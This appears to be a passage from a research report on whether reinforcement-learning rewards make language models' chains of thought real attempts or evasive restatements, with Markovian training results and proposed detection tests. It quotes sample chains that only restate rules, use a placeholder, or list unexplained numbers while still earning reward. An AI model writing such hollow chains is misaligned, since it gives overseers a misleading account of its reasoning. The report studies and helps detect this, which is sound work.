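- For a problem from the board game Go, it wrote, "Black should play a move that maximizes their capturing potential."
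- On Futoshiki, it wrote only that the player needs to solve the puzzle by finding the correct number for each cell. (Llama-3.2-3B ended up with even less on this task. Its whole chain was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.)

These are among the clearest examples of restating under any reward, but a penalty for mistakes can't have caused them, because a wrong answer never received a lower reward than no answer. The researchers suggest that the model learned to answer directly and didn't need the chain. To check, they trained it again without chains. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained without chains was about 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where either measure ended high, the model trained with chains was 18 points more accurate. On the first group of tasks, answers were evidently as likely to be right after a summary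 as after an attempt, so the reward gave the model no reason to attempt the steps in writing.

The model may still have missed a better strategy. For eight tasks with both measures near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained it on worked chains from a stronger model, but not on the answers. After the same reward training, accuracy reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples, compared with about 30% without any. Causal importance rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, and sufficiency from under 0.1 to as much as 0.75. These results fit the local optimum in the two-choice model. But the examples did more than restore a lost habit, because they also taught the model how to solve the tasks.

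Outcome rewards can make a model's answers depend more on its chain of thought. On the hardest level of MATH problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Among the 40 tasks, causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

High scores don't mean that the reasoning is sound, either. One printed MATH chain from the trained model correctly gives an area as 4.5, but it treats the region, which is a square, as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5.

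Adding either measure to the reward raised both without changing accuracy much. Scores under the stricter test rose too, so the improvement wasn't just from copying the question. But some chains were hardly better. After training with the sufficiency reward, the printed Sudoku chain was still a statement of the rules. After training with the causal reward, a chain about a binary string filled two lists with unexplained numbers, such as 992 and 210, and gave 557 as the answer. That chain contains steps that could be wrong, and the answer may well depend on them, but the steps make no sense.

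### When the model cannot see the question

Developers can also force the answer to depend on the chain. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, hide the question when the model predicts the answer, so everything it needs must be in the chain. They call this Markovian training, after processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The reward is

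$$R = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c) - \log \pi'(a \mid c')$$

where $a$ is the known answer, $c$ is the model's chain, and $c'$ is a chain that a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi'$, wrote for the same question. As in *RLP*, the frozen copy's score cancels within each group.

The table compares this method with one that lets the model see the question.

| Test | Before training | Question visible | Question hidden |
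|---|---|---|---|
| Long addition | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |

On the addition problems, the model originally listed all the numbers and wrote down a wrong total. After training with a log-probability reward, it added them one at a time, starting with lines such as "6 + 89 = 95". In this case the reward moved the model from something close to restating the problem towards a real attempt, possibly because each small addition is easy and careful attempts were already likely to succeed.

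Viteri and colleagues then damaged the chains by deleting or changing parts of them. This lowered the probability of the known answer more in models trained with the question hidden than in models trained with it visible. The result shows that the answer depends on the chain, but not that the chain contains an attempt to solve the problem. When the question is hidden, even a chain that only restates the question is useful, because the model has no other access to it.

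Suppose that in the bakery problem, with the question hidden, the right answer has a probability of 0.03 after an empty chain and 0.25 after a full restatement. Under a log-probability reward, the restatement then earns 2.1 more than the empty chain. If the probabilities after right and wrong attempts are still 0.90 and 0.01, an attempt must still succeed about 72% of the time to match the summary's reward on average. Hiding the question should therefore prevent chains from shrinking to nothing, but it gives the model no additional reason to attempt the hard step.

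The researchers also found that chains Llama 3.1 8B wrote for GSM8K problems helped Mistral, Phi and even GPT-2 predict the answers. GPT-2's improvement is the most informative because the model is much too weak to solve most of the problems from a restatement. This suggests that the chains contained worked-out results, although a weak model can also just copy the final answer if the chain states it.

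### Which tests to combine

The table shows the expected results of several tests on the three bakery chains from the start of this report, if the model and the reader behave as described. The reader is another model that can solve the problem itself.

| Test | Correct attempt | Attempt with one error | Evasive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the chain and keep the question | The answer changes | The answer changes | The answer stays much the same |
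| Delete the chain with the question hidden | The answer changes | The answer changes | The answer changes |
| Ask the reader to answer from the chain alone | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Remove restated facts and the final answer, then ask the reader | 8 | 4 | No answer |

Deleting the chain while the question is hidden can't distinguish a summary from an attempt to solve the problem. Giving the chain to a capable reader can't either, because the reader can solve the problem from a summary. A developer therefore needs to delete the chain while the question is visible, and separately to remove the restated facts and the final answer from the chain and show a reader what remains.

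Each of these two tests catches cases the other misses. If a chain restates the question and ends with "so I will guess 6", deleting it may change the answer because the model made its guess there, but without the guess a reader would find nothing to work with. A chain can also contain a complete calculation that the model doesn't use. It would satisfy the reader, but deleting it wouldn't change the answer. A chain that passes both tests contains steps that go beyond the question and affect the answer. The failed attempt also passes, as it should, so a developer has to check separately whether the steps are right.

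Removing restated facts can also remove parts of the reasoning. If the final answer is 4 and the software deletes every text match for it, it could also delete the divisor in "16 ÷ 4". Removing paraphrases can delete a hard step that is worded like an earlier line, and a similarity penalty can make the same error.

Deleting a recap from the middle of a chain shows little about whether it helps, because the model can still read the earlier steps. A better test is to start several continuations from the same point, some with the recap and some with an equally long copy of recent text, and remove the older text from both. If the continuations with the recap reach the right answer more often, the recap has preserved something the model needed.
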